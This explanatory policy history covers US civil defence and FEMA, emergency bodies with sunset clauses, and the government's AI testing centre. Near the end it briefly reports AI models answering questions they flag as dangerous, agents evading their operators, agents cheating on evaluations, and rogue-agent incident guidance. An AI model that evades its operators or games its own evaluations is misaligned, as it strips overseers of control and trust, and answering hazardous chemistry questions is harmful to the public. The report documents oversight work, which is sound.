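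The Act barred the use of federal money for state and local staff or equipment, according to Roberts, so states and cities paid for most of their own civil defence. They wanted it to be useful in peacetime too. Sirens, evacuation routes and radio networks work as well for floods as for air raids, and officials came to call this overlap "dual use". By 1955, 39 states let their civil defence programmes deal with natural disasters. Federal leaders accepted this because it was easier to win support for a programme with some everyday value. They had also given the Civil Defense Administration responsibility for federal disaster relief in 1953.

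After a fire destroyed hundreds of homes in Bel-Air, Los Angeles, the city's civil defence staff ran the response from their command posts and used their knowledge of grants to get federal money for the clean-up. Their director said civil defence had passed its stiffest test. In 1965 Hurricane Betsy drove 30,000 of the 40,000 residents of St. Bernard Parish, next to New Orleans, out of their homes, and the local civil defence agency found them shelter in schools and gyms. The nuclear weapons physicist Edward Teller complained that New Orleans had evacuated too slowly, and argued that a city unprepared for a hurricane was not prepared for a bomb either. The mayor, who also judged civil defence by its response to the hurricane, replied that the city had the best there was.

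Dual use did not always save local civil defence offices. In October 1962 a windstorm killed forty people in Oregon, and Portland's civil defence office failed to give proper warning. The city council abolished the office the next year, but the fire and police departments took over its underground command centre and evacuation plans.

Roberts credits loose federal control for all this and thinks today's homeland security officials should copy it. The argument is good for storms but weaker for nuclear attack, since the same loose control left North Carolina with licensed public shelter space for under 3 percent of its people in October 1962. But tighter control might not have helped much, because nobody knew how to protect a large city from hydrogen bombs at a price Congress would pay. Officials gradually turned to disaster relief, a job they could do.

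### Two jobs under many names

Presidents reorganised this work so often that the names are confusing. It is easier to follow the two jobs.

| Years | Preparing for attack | Federal disaster relief |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–58 | Federal Civil Defense Administration | Federal Civil Defense Administration |
| 1958–61 | Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization | Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization |
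| 1961–73 | Defense Department | An emergency planning office under the president |
| 1973–79 | Defense Department | Department of Housing and Urban Development |
| 1979–2003 | FEMA | FEMA |
| 2003–07 | Department of Homeland Security, increasingly outside FEMA | FEMA, inside Homeland Security |
| Since 2007 | FEMA, inside Homeland Security | FEMA, inside Homeland Security |

Peters and Hogwood would call most of these changes successions. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 largely because governors were tired of dealing with a different federal office for each kind of emergency.

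The merger did not at first settle whether civil defence or disaster relief took priority. In 1981 Congress amended the civil defence law to let states also spend federal civil defence money on natural disasters, provided this did not weaken their preparations for attack. A year later the Reagan administration asked for $4.2 billion over seven years, mainly for plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war. Congress granted only part of the money, and many local governments refused to draw up the plans. FEMA also spent heavily on secret arrangements to keep the government running after an attack.

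Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992 and destroyed more than 25,000 homes. FEMA waited for the state to specify what it needed, but state officials did not yet know, partly because the storm had cut off the worst-hit areas. On the third day Kate Hale, who ran emergency management in the county around Miami, asked on television where the cavalry was. President Bush sent thousands of troops. Some members of Congress wanted to abolish FEMA.

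President Clinton instead appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas and was the first FEMA head with that background. Witt adopted all-hazards planning in earnest, in which planners start with the tasks that nearly every disaster requires, such as warning, moving and sheltering people and keeping radios working. They then add plans for the particular demands of an earthquake or a chemical spill. Witt reorganised FEMA around the stages of a disaster and sent staff and supplies towards storms before they made landfall. After the Mississippi floods of 1993, FEMA also helped buy out thousands of homes that were likely to flood again.

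In 1994 Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act and moved what remained of it into the main disaster relief law, so civil defence no longer had its own statute. Local practice had shifted towards disaster relief about forty years earlier. It probably took both the Soviet collapse of 1991 and Hurricane Andrew to change the federal agency, because the collapse removed its old priority and the hurricane embarrassed officials who had neglected disaster relief.

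### Terrorism takes most of the grants

The September 11 attacks reversed the order of priorities again. In March 2003 FEMA, until then an independent agency, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), alongside the Transportation Security Administration. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) found that almost three-quarters of DHS grant money for police, fire and other emergency services in 2005 went to programmes explicitly aimed at terrorism. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars, excluding relief payments after disasters.

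| Budget year | Terrorism grants | All-hazards grants | Terrorism's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 103 | 56% |
| 2002 | 403 | 538 | 43% |
| 2003 | 2,500 | 918 | 73% |
| 2004 | 2,925 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 2005 | 2,385 | 960 | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | 2,640 | 720 | 79% |

The all-hazards money also grew, about ninefold between 2001 and 2005, so terrorism did not simply take dollars away from floods and storms. But $715 million of the 2005 total went to fire departments, while the grant that paid for state and local emergency managers, who plan evacuations, was $180 million. Louisiana's emergency management funding from this programme, including the state's own contribution, rose from $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005. State officials thought it covered about half of what they needed.

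The crowding out is easier to see in what officials planned and practised. Of the 15 disaster scenarios the White House wrote to guide national preparation, 12 were terrorist attacks and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic. DHS officials told GAO that they worried less about natural disasters because the country had plenty of experience with them and data on them. That is a fair reason to study terrorism more closely, but the officials were assuming that experience with ordinary floods prepares a government for an extraordinary one.

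DHS also listed 36 abilities that local responders needed between them. GAO judged that 30 applied to every kind of disaster, and five of the other six concerned preventing an attack. So in principle most of the terrorism money could have helped with hurricanes. Local officials tried to use it that way, much as their predecessors had in the 1950s, but found the grant rules restrictive. One wanted dual-use purchases so that equipment would not be "rotting on the shelf". Of the 39 departments that answered a question about DHS training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the figure can't be generalized to the whole country.

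FEMA meanwhile lost much of its influence over disaster preparation. In the 2005 budget year DHS moved the emergency management grants, which had let FEMA influence how states planned and trained, to an office that had begun as a terrorism programme in the Justice Department. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA’s Disaster Management Activities* (2006) found that FEMA staff had to divert travel money to attend state exercises. FEMA had one employee planning its own exercises. In the Defense Department exercises it joined, storms were usually combined with a terrorist attack. One in 2004 simulated a dirty bomb going off as a hurricane struck Texas.

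### What explains the failure after Katrina

In 2001 FEMA ranked a major hurricane in New Orleans among the country's three most likely catastrophes. In July 2004 it gathered more than 350 officials to plan for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded the city. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2006) called the exercise "remarkably prescient". The resulting plan was still a draft when Hurricane Katrina arrived on 29 August 2005, broke the levees and flooded most of New Orleans. The inspector general counted 1,326 deaths across three states and more than 700,000 people displaced. Federal help was slow and confused for the first week.

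Evidence supports the single-threat explanation. FEMA asked for an extra $4.5 million in the 2005 budget, about a five-hundredth of that year's terrorism grants, to write catastrophe plans with five of the highest-risk communities, and did not get it. FEMA paid for the Pam exercise by cutting other programmes. A second round, due in April 2005, would have covered transport, communications and security, all of which went badly wrong after Katrina, but FEMA's leaders never approved the money.

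But some of the decay began before the focus on terrorism. FEMA stopped running large exercises in 1998, under Witt, because staff doubted that they were worth the expense. In 2000 it dropped a rule that required states to practise for different kinds of disaster over a four-year cycle. Apart from hurricane evacuation studies, the DHS Office of Inspector General found no FEMA planning from before 2001 that was specifically for catastrophic natural disasters. The all-hazards agency of the 1990s had therefore also prepared mainly for disasters of ordinary size.

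Poor leadership and management made things worse. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little experience of disasters before joining the agency. More than a hundred posts in its response division were vacant in June 2005, and FEMA had reorganised more than five times in a decade. Under a new national plan, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, could label a disaster "catastrophic" and speed up federal help without waiting for states to ask, but GAO notes that he did not do so for Katrina. The plan came out of the reorganisation after September 11, and many officials did not yet understand their roles in it.

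Local conditions mattered at least as much. The mayor of New Orleans did not order everyone to leave until the day before landfall. The storm destroyed telephone lines and radio towers, and many police officers and firefighters lost their own homes. The levees, which the Army Corps of Engineers had designed, failed partly because of engineering mistakes, and FEMA could not have prevented the flooding however it was organised.

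Comparing states helps separate these causes, since they all worked under the same federal grant rules. The inspector general praised the joint command that FEMA and state staff set up in Mississippi and Alabama. Florida needed much less federal help after Hurricane Wilma two months later than North Carolina had after a weaker storm in 2003. If the focus on terrorism had been the main cause, results should have varied less between states. But the comparison is rough, because New Orleans lies largely below sea level and had by far the hardest evacuation.

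The focus on terrorism probably made the federal response slower and less organised, but it does not explain most of the disaster. It also failed to prepare the government for some terrorist attacks, despite about $11 billion in preparedness grants since 2002. Terrorists could have blown up the same levees, and the city would have needed the same boats, buses and radios. GAO admitted that it knew very little about how states had spent the money, but many grants came with strict rules that steered states towards gear for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Officials had neglected evacuation, which several of those weapons would also have required.

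### The reform law of 2006

Some members of Congress wanted to make FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency again, while others wanted to leave it in DHS with stronger powers. The second group won. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which became law in October 2006, returned the preparedness grants and exercises to FEMA, largely barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from moving FEMA's functions elsewhere, and let FEMA send help before a state asked. FEMA's head must now have a background in emergency management and at least five years of leadership experience.

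Results came slowly. A DHS official told Congress that FEMA had made progress but was generally not fully ready for a catastrophe (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2008). GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) found that FEMA still had to complete its planning, exercises and assessments and link them together.

A 2007 law kept the two largest grant programmes focused on terrorism, but let states use the money for other disasters if the spending also helped them prepare for an attack. States had worked out this kind of dual use for themselves in the 1950s, and the law made it a condition of the grant.

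### Shrink it or close it

In January 2025 President Trump suggested getting rid of FEMA and appointed a council to review it. In May the acting head, Cameron Hamilton, told Congress that closing the agency would not be in the public interest, and he lost his job the next day. His replacement, David Richardson, came from the DHS office that counters weapons of mass destruction and had no background in disaster relief. The 2006 law's requirements apply only to a permanent administrator, and the administration relied on temporary heads for a year and a half.

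Richardson set out to close or drastically shrink the agency and left in November 2025. By September 2026, Hersher (2026) had reported in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* that Richardson thought the administration had given up on abolition. Hamilton had returned in August, this time with Senate confirmation, as Frank (2026) reported in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*. The agency's allies had proved hard to beat because every state expects to need disaster money eventually and, as Healy and Malhotra found, voters reward presidents for relief.

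The dispute is now about how much FEMA will pay for. The review council, whose members Trump chose, proposed an overhaul that would make aid harder for survivors to get and shift costs to states and local agencies, according to an analysis described in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. Supporters of the change think states have come to rely on Washington for disasters they could afford to handle. Richardson makes this case in *Last Chance*, a November 2026 opinion article, and describes a leaked FEMA memo that calls for winding down routine disaster assistance within six months. Richardson doubts that this will happen, because political appointees fear the headlines, and argues that headquarters, which has roughly 6,000 people, would need only about 1,000 to do the tasks the law strictly requires.

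Federal aid has already become less predictable, without any change in the law. Governors request disaster declarations, and the president decides whether to grant them. Trump has taken longer to approve requests, and denials have fallen disproportionately on Democratic-led states, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026). The pattern alone doesn't prove favouritism, since some requests involve less damage than others, but it leaves governors unable to plan. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, found the agency rebuilding after a year of upheaval while states remained unsure what help to expect. If FEMA keeps to the timetable in the leaked memo, routine assistance will end at about the time the 2027 hurricane season begins.

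## Emergency bodies created with an end date

FEMA's opponents would have to get a law through Congress to abolish it, while its allies need only block one. A sunset clause instead requires a body's supporters to find the votes, because it ends a body or a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Congress has put end dates on several of its responses to emergencies. The results range from an agency that closed a year early to a three-year programme that is still running 24 years later.

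### A clean-up that could be finished

In the 1980s high interest rates ruined many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages. They had to pay savers more than they earned on old loans. By the end of 1987, 505 thrifts were insolvent, and their losses had overwhelmed the public fund that insured their deposits. In August 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) to take over failed thrifts, protect their depositors and sell their assets. The law set 31 December 1996 as the RTC's closing date.

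The RTC closed on 31 December 1995. GAO's *Financial Audit* (1996) gives the final accounts. The RTC had dealt with 747 thrifts holding $402 billion in assets, and only about $8 billion of those assets remained to be sold. The estimated cost was $87.9 billion, most of it from taxpayers, which was less than the $105 billion Congress had provided.

At first the RTC could take in only thrifts that failed by August 1992. Congress extended this deadline to September 1993 and later to mid-1995, but the 1993 law that granted the last extension also moved the RTC's closing date a year earlier.

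The RTC could meet the earlier date because its workload had a limit. Once it stopped accepting thrifts on 30 June 1995, every sale reduced the remaining work, and anyone could check how much was left. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a permanent agency, took responsibility for any thrift that failed later, so the country no longer needed a special body for failed thrifts.

According to the FDIC's testimony to Congress (1995), both agencies had also expected the surge of work to be temporary, and from 1992 they gave nearly all recruits time-limited jobs. By spring 1995 the RTC had shrunk from 8,500 staff to about 5,200, three-quarters of whom held such jobs. The permanent staff had a right to work at the FDIC. Both groups therefore had much less to lose from the RTC's closure than the officials Downs expected to fight for their bureau's survival.

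The RTC's unpopularity may also have helped. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* (2008), critics accused the RTC first of dumping property at low prices and then of selling it too slowly, and it turned to bulk sales in mid-1990. In 1991 a congressman proposed replacing it with a private programme. The haste probably cost money, since GAO found that weak supervision of contractors may have reduced what the RTC recovered.

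The FDIC also inherited unfinished work, including about 300 failed thrifts whose affairs were not yet settled, some 700 active contracts, and the property that was hardest to sell, some of it contaminated.

The deadline on the RTC's funding probably did more harm than the end date set for the RTC itself. In December 1991 Congress gave it $25 billion but required it to commit the money by 1 April 1992. The RTC still had $18.3 billion uncommitted on that date and could not use it until Congress lifted the deadline in December 1993. In the meantime it had to slow its work on failed thrifts.

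### Two watchdogs from the same law

The CARES Act of March 2020, Congress's main Covid-19 relief law, created two bodies to look for fraud and waste in the spending. The Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery was a new office inside the Treasury, and the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee was a panel of inspectors general from existing agencies. The figures below come from the Treasury Department's *Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery*, Government Executive's *End of pandemic inspector general's office could hurt ongoing efforts* (2025), and *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026), testimony by the committee's executive director.

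| | Special inspector general | Accountability committee |
|---|---|---|
| Area of work | Two loan programmes worth $20.2 billion | Pandemic spending across the government |
| Staff | 56 in 2021, 11 planned for the final year | 28 in early 2026, plus contractors |
| Money | $62.3 million in all | About $18.5 million a year |
| Results, by its own count | $196.5 million in financial benefits, 32 guilty pleas | Helped to recover over $500 million |
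| First end date | 27 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| Outcome | Closed on that date | Extended to 30 September 2034 |

The special inspector general's office had about 40 open cases when it shut down. It referred some to other agencies, mostly the Justice Department, and closed the rest. A former agent predicted that some would "fade away". The timing was poor because borrowers in the larger of the two programmes owed 70 percent of each loan in its fifth year, which fell mostly in 2025. SIGPR's *A Small Govt Agency Saved Taxpayers’ Millions*, the office's own argument for staying open, objected that it would close just as the Treasury found out how many borrowers had defaulted.

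There was still a reasonable case for closing it. The two programmes had made fewer than 1,900 loans, and 94 percent of the office's investigations also involved fraud against the much larger relief programmes that other watchdogs policed. Like the RTC, the office had a limited amount of work, but Congress had set its end date at five years after the Act, regardless of when the loans fell due.

Congress probably treated the two bodies differently because the committee had built something other agencies used. Its database combined more than a billion records from over 60 sources, and its analysts had supported more than 50 investigative offices. The results in the table do not explain the difference, since both bodies claimed to bring in several times what they cost, though the special inspector general's benefits may be overstated. An earlier total of about $42 million included $11.9 million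 in court-ordered restitution, which offenders often cannot pay.

Congress had also seen the effects of closing a similar database. In 2009 it created the Recovery Board to oversee stimulus spending after the financial crisis, set to close in 2013, a date it later moved to 2015. The board's data centre helped inspectors general find risky contractors and linked companies. GAO's *Federal Spending Accountability* (2015), published two weeks before the board closed, warned that smaller watchdogs could not afford to replace the centre. The Treasury declined to take over the centre's equipment, citing cost and its lack of investigative powers.

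Five years later, agencies sent out trillions of dollars in pandemic relief without such a centre. The accountability committee estimated that three programmes had paid about $79 billion on applications with potentially stolen or invalid Social Security numbers, which a simple check could have flagged. The estimate, published three months before the committee was due to close, covers potential rather than proven fraud. Even if it is several times too high, keeping the old centre would have cost far less. Michael Horowitz, who then chaired the committee, reminded Congress in the *Horowitz Statement* (2024) that GAO had recommended a permanent centre and expected it to save a billion dollars or more a year.

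Legislative timing also mattered. In July 2025 Republicans extended the committee through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. Route Fifty's *Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025) reported that the provision "snuck into law". The special inspector general depended on separate bills backed by Senator Joni Ernst. Congress took no action on the first, and the second never reached a floor vote. The office's end date fell three months before the Act passed. If that date had been in September, the Act might have extended the office too, though a former official blamed budget cuts for its closure.

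The extension also gave the committee oversight of programmes funded by the 2025 law, including shipbuilding, immigration enforcement and farm payments. Its tools are good at finding false identities, which were involved in much pandemic fraud. Shipbuilding fraud is more likely to involve rigged bids or substandard parts, and Dieffenbach told Congress that the committee was still exploring how to detect such schemes. He also asked for a new name that would not refer to the pandemic. This widening is a form of mission drift, which Congress openly approved in return for keeping the database.

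The committee may not last until its new end date in 2034. In June 2026 the House voted 240 to 181 for a bill that would fold it into a new anti-fraud inspector general at the Treasury, according to Government Executive's *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (2026). Supporters say this would make its work permanent, while most Democrats fear it would weaken the independence of inspectors general. In September a House panel also advanced a bill to abolish the council of inspectors general that houses the committee, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

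### A programme that lapsed by accident

After the September 11 attacks, officials worried that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal chemicals to make a bomb. In 2006, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security regulate security at such plants for three years, then renewed the programme several times. Sites had to report their dangerous chemicals. If the department judged a site high-risk, the owner had to write a security plan, admit inspectors and submit the names of people with access to the chemicals for checks against terrorist watchlists.

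The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023, when its last renewal ran out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension. Senators tried to take up the House bill on 26 July by a procedure that a single objection can stop, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The Senate then left for its summer break without passing an extension.

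When the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expired in 2023, about 3,300 high-risk sites were no longer bound by them, according to a government notice reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect sites or make them follow their security plans. It had been scheduling 160 inspections and checking 9,000 names a month, according to agency figures in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023).

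CISA now offers voluntary advice and urges sites to keep their security measures in place. Many sites probably have, since fences and guards also deter ordinary thieves. But companies cannot search the government's terrorist watchlists themselves, so no voluntary scheme can replace the name checks. J. J. Keller's guide for companies, *What happened to CFATS (Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards) at 6 CFR 27?* (2024), noted at the end of 2024 that the rules were still printed in the federal code but that CISA could not enforce them. Based on its earlier monthly rates, CISA had by then missed about 2,700 inspections and 153,000 name checks.

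This ending had little to do with whether the programme worked. Almost the whole House wanted to keep it, but the vote came too close to the deadline for a review or a compromise. The harm done by the lapse is also hard to judge. As with the White House pandemic office, few people outside government would notice the work had stopped unless something went wrong.

### The three-year measure that kept going

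Insurers lost so much in the September 11 attacks that they began to exclude terrorism from business policies. Banks often require terrorism cover before they will lend on an office tower, so builders and property owners asked for help. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 required insurers to offer it and promised that the Treasury would pay part of the losses from a large attack. Congress meant the act to last three years, until private insurers could price the risk themselves.

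Congress has renewed the programme four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. In the table, the deductible is what an insurer must pay before the Treasury contributes, as a share of one year's premiums on the types of policy covered.

| Law | Expiry | Deductible | Treasury's share above the deductible | Total losses needed before the Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | End of 2005 | 7%, rising to 15% | 90% | $5 million |
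| 2005 | End of 2007 | 17.5%, rising to 20% | 90%, falling to 85% | $50 million, rising to $100 million |
| 2007 | End of 2014 | 20% | 85% | $100 million |
| 2015 | End of 2020 | 20% | 85%, falling to 80% | $100 million, rising to $200 million |
| 2019 | End of 2027 | 20% | 80% | $200 million |

Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums for these policies and an attack costs it $1 billion. In 2003 it would have paid a $70 million deductible and a tenth of the rest, or $163 million in all. Today it would pay a $200 million deductible and a fifth of the rest, or $360 million. Its share has more than doubled, although the Treasury would still pay most of the loss.

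Some of the deadlines did force a useful review. The renewals of 2005 and 2015 moved costs from taxpayers to insurers, which legislators who wanted a smaller programme could demand in exchange for their votes. The 2005 law also dropped some kinds of cover, such as commercial vehicle insurance. But Congress extended the programme to attacks by domestic terrorists in 2007, and in 2019 it kept the main terms and ordered a study of cyberterrorism. Higgs's ratchet fits this history fairly well, because the programme is less generous than it was after the attacks but still exists.

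The next renewal looks close to routine. On 29 June 2026, 18 months before the programme was due to expire, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to the end of 2034. The bill's sponsor called the bill one of the "must-pass measures of this Congress" in Office of Rep. Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), and noted that the programme has never paid a claim. Renewing it has therefore cost taxpayers very little so far, but nobody has seen how it would work after an attack.

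The bill would change little. It would give the government 90 days to decide whether an event counted as terrorism, according to the National Association of Realtors' *House Passes 7-Year Terrorism Insurance Extension* (2026). From 2029, it would also raise the losses an attack must cause to qualify from $5 million to $10 million, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). This increase hardly matters because the Treasury pays nothing until losses reach $200 million.

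In mid-July the bill was waiting for the Senate. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again in the next Congress. They would still have nearly a year before the programme expired, but insurers decide on policies months ahead, so property owners could see changes in their cover well before then.

The terrorism insurance programme has lapsed once. In December 2014 Senator Tom Coburn blocked its renewal over an unrelated section on licensing insurance agents, and it expired on 31 December. Congress renewed it in the first days of the next session, and it was back in force by 12 January 2015. One senator stopped the chemical programme in much the same way, but 17 months later it had still not been restored.

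The difference probably lies in who a lapse hurts. Building owners who lose their cover may break the terms of their loans, so they, their banks and their insurers call their senators within days. A chemical company, by contrast, saves money when it no longer has to admit inspectors. Chemical trade groups did ask Congress to restore the security programme, but their members could carry on without it.

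### Evidence from the states

Congress uses sunset clauses selectively, so most systematic evidence comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, requiring agencies to justify their existence at regular intervals or close. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* counts 35 states that adopted such laws in the 1970s and 1980s. The campaign group Common Cause found that states had closed 271 boards and agencies by 1982, but a later count put the total at only 325 in January 1989. That is about nine closures per state, most of them in the first few years. Closures may have slowed because the first reviews removed the weakest bodies, or because legislators tired of reviewing.

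By the 1990s several states had repealed or replaced their sunset laws, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which describes the research on the laws' effects as mixed. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* shows that in 1992 one state abolished its sunset law and another stopped having its agencies expire automatically every six years. The second state's legislature must now pass a bill to close an agency, which again favors those who want to keep it.

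Sunset clauses seem to have more effect on rules than on agencies. In the chemical case, for example, the rules lost their force but CISA survived. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove, 2016) compared how the fifty states review regulations and found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation most. The study does not show whether the lost rules were useless. States that choose sunset provisions may also already dislike regulation, which would exaggerate the effect. But the finding is plausible, because a rule has no staff to defend it.

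Cicero Institute's *New Research* points out that earlier studies lumped together sunsets for agencies, sunsets for rules, and reviews led by the executive.

Texas has had its sunset system since 1977. A commission reviews each agency before its end date, takes evidence in public and recommends changes, and the legislature then decides whether to renew the agency and on what terms. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* credits this process with closing unnecessary agencies, saving money and updating old laws. The commission is judging its own work, but its method avoids one weakness of the chemical programme's renewal by giving legislators something to vote on before the deadline besides a simple extension.

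An end date gives bargaining power to people who want something unrelated to the agency. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the renewal as leverage for other bills, including one on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

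## The American AI testing centre since 2023

The American government's AI testing centre has no end date, because no law created it. The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff have tested AI models under all three names.

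ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and during 2023 prominent researchers and heads of AI companies warned that later systems might help people build weapons or escape human control. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Vice President Harris announced the institute two days later. Alarm had built up over about a year, much as it had over Japanese takeovers in the 1980s, and no disaster prompted the institute, so it is an emergency-born agency only in a loose sense.

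### How the testing works

The centre cannot make a company do anything. It signs agreements with developers, who then let government staff test their models, sometimes before public release. The staff look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and tell the developer what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. A company that submits a model for testing gets only the findings and some goodwill, not the legal protection that companies get for filing a deal with the Committee on Foreign Investment.

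Much of the testing concerns "uplift", or how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers and governments, worked on it with the centre, and the government chose the subject. Each question, such as how to synthesise a protein, has both harmless and harmful uses.

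Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. The researchers were more surprised that models often identified a question as possibly dangerous but answered it anyway. They had expected models to answer more readily when the benefit was high and the risk low, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions secret because a model trained on them can score well without being more capable.

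A written test like this measures what a model knows, but finding out whether a beginner could use the answers to make a dangerous chemical takes experiments with people. The centre is still working out how to run those studies well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

### Three names

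| | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research | The same |
| Risks covered | Misuse for weapons, hacking and sexual abuse imagery, and wider risks to public safety | "Demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, plus dangers from foreign AI systems | The same |
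| Money from Congress | $10 million in 2024 | Up to $10 million in 2026 | About $10 million a year |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Commerce Department decision | Commerce Department decision |

The AI Safety Institute changed less in 2025 than its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised to build on voluntary testing rather than regulate AI models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a few days before the announcement the administration was planning to keep "safety" in the title, and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed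 the result as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The centre's new task list also included work of a different kind: comparing American models with those of rival countries, looking for hidden "backdoors" in foreign systems, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The centre has since tested several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, test models that the government might use.

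Little but the vocabulary changed when the centre took its third name. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that he ordered the whole executive branch to adopt the term. The current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI".

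### Is a short list of risks better?

The centre's staff is too small to study every harm from AI properly, and tests of hacking or chemistry produce results that another laboratory can check. Both parties want to keep AI out of the hands of weapon-makers, but many Republicans had come to associate "AI safety" with censorship and red tape. The institute survived after Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, though it may have had to give up the word "safety" and the more disputed subjects to do so.

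Security seems to have mattered at least as much as evidence when the Commerce Department chose the risks, so "demonstrable" does not really describe its choice. Researchers have documented bias in hiring software at length, for example, but it is not on the list. A danger also becomes demonstrable only after somebody has paid for the tests. In mid-2025, AI agents had been found evading their operators mostly in laboratories. By September 2026, there were enough alarming reports of real cases that Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

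The centre's remit has narrowed on paper, but in practice it has not kept strictly to its list. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends government networks, and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing guidance on AI incidents (NSA (2026)). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend (2026)). The centre's research blog also covers agents that cheat on their own evaluations.

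### April to June 2026

Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed Burns after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

The same month, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In Washington, the jump got more attention than the uncertainty. A former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation called the new vulnerabilities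 a "massive wake-up call".

By May the centre had added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department then removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without explaining why.

Meanwhile the White House was drafting an executive order. Officials reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

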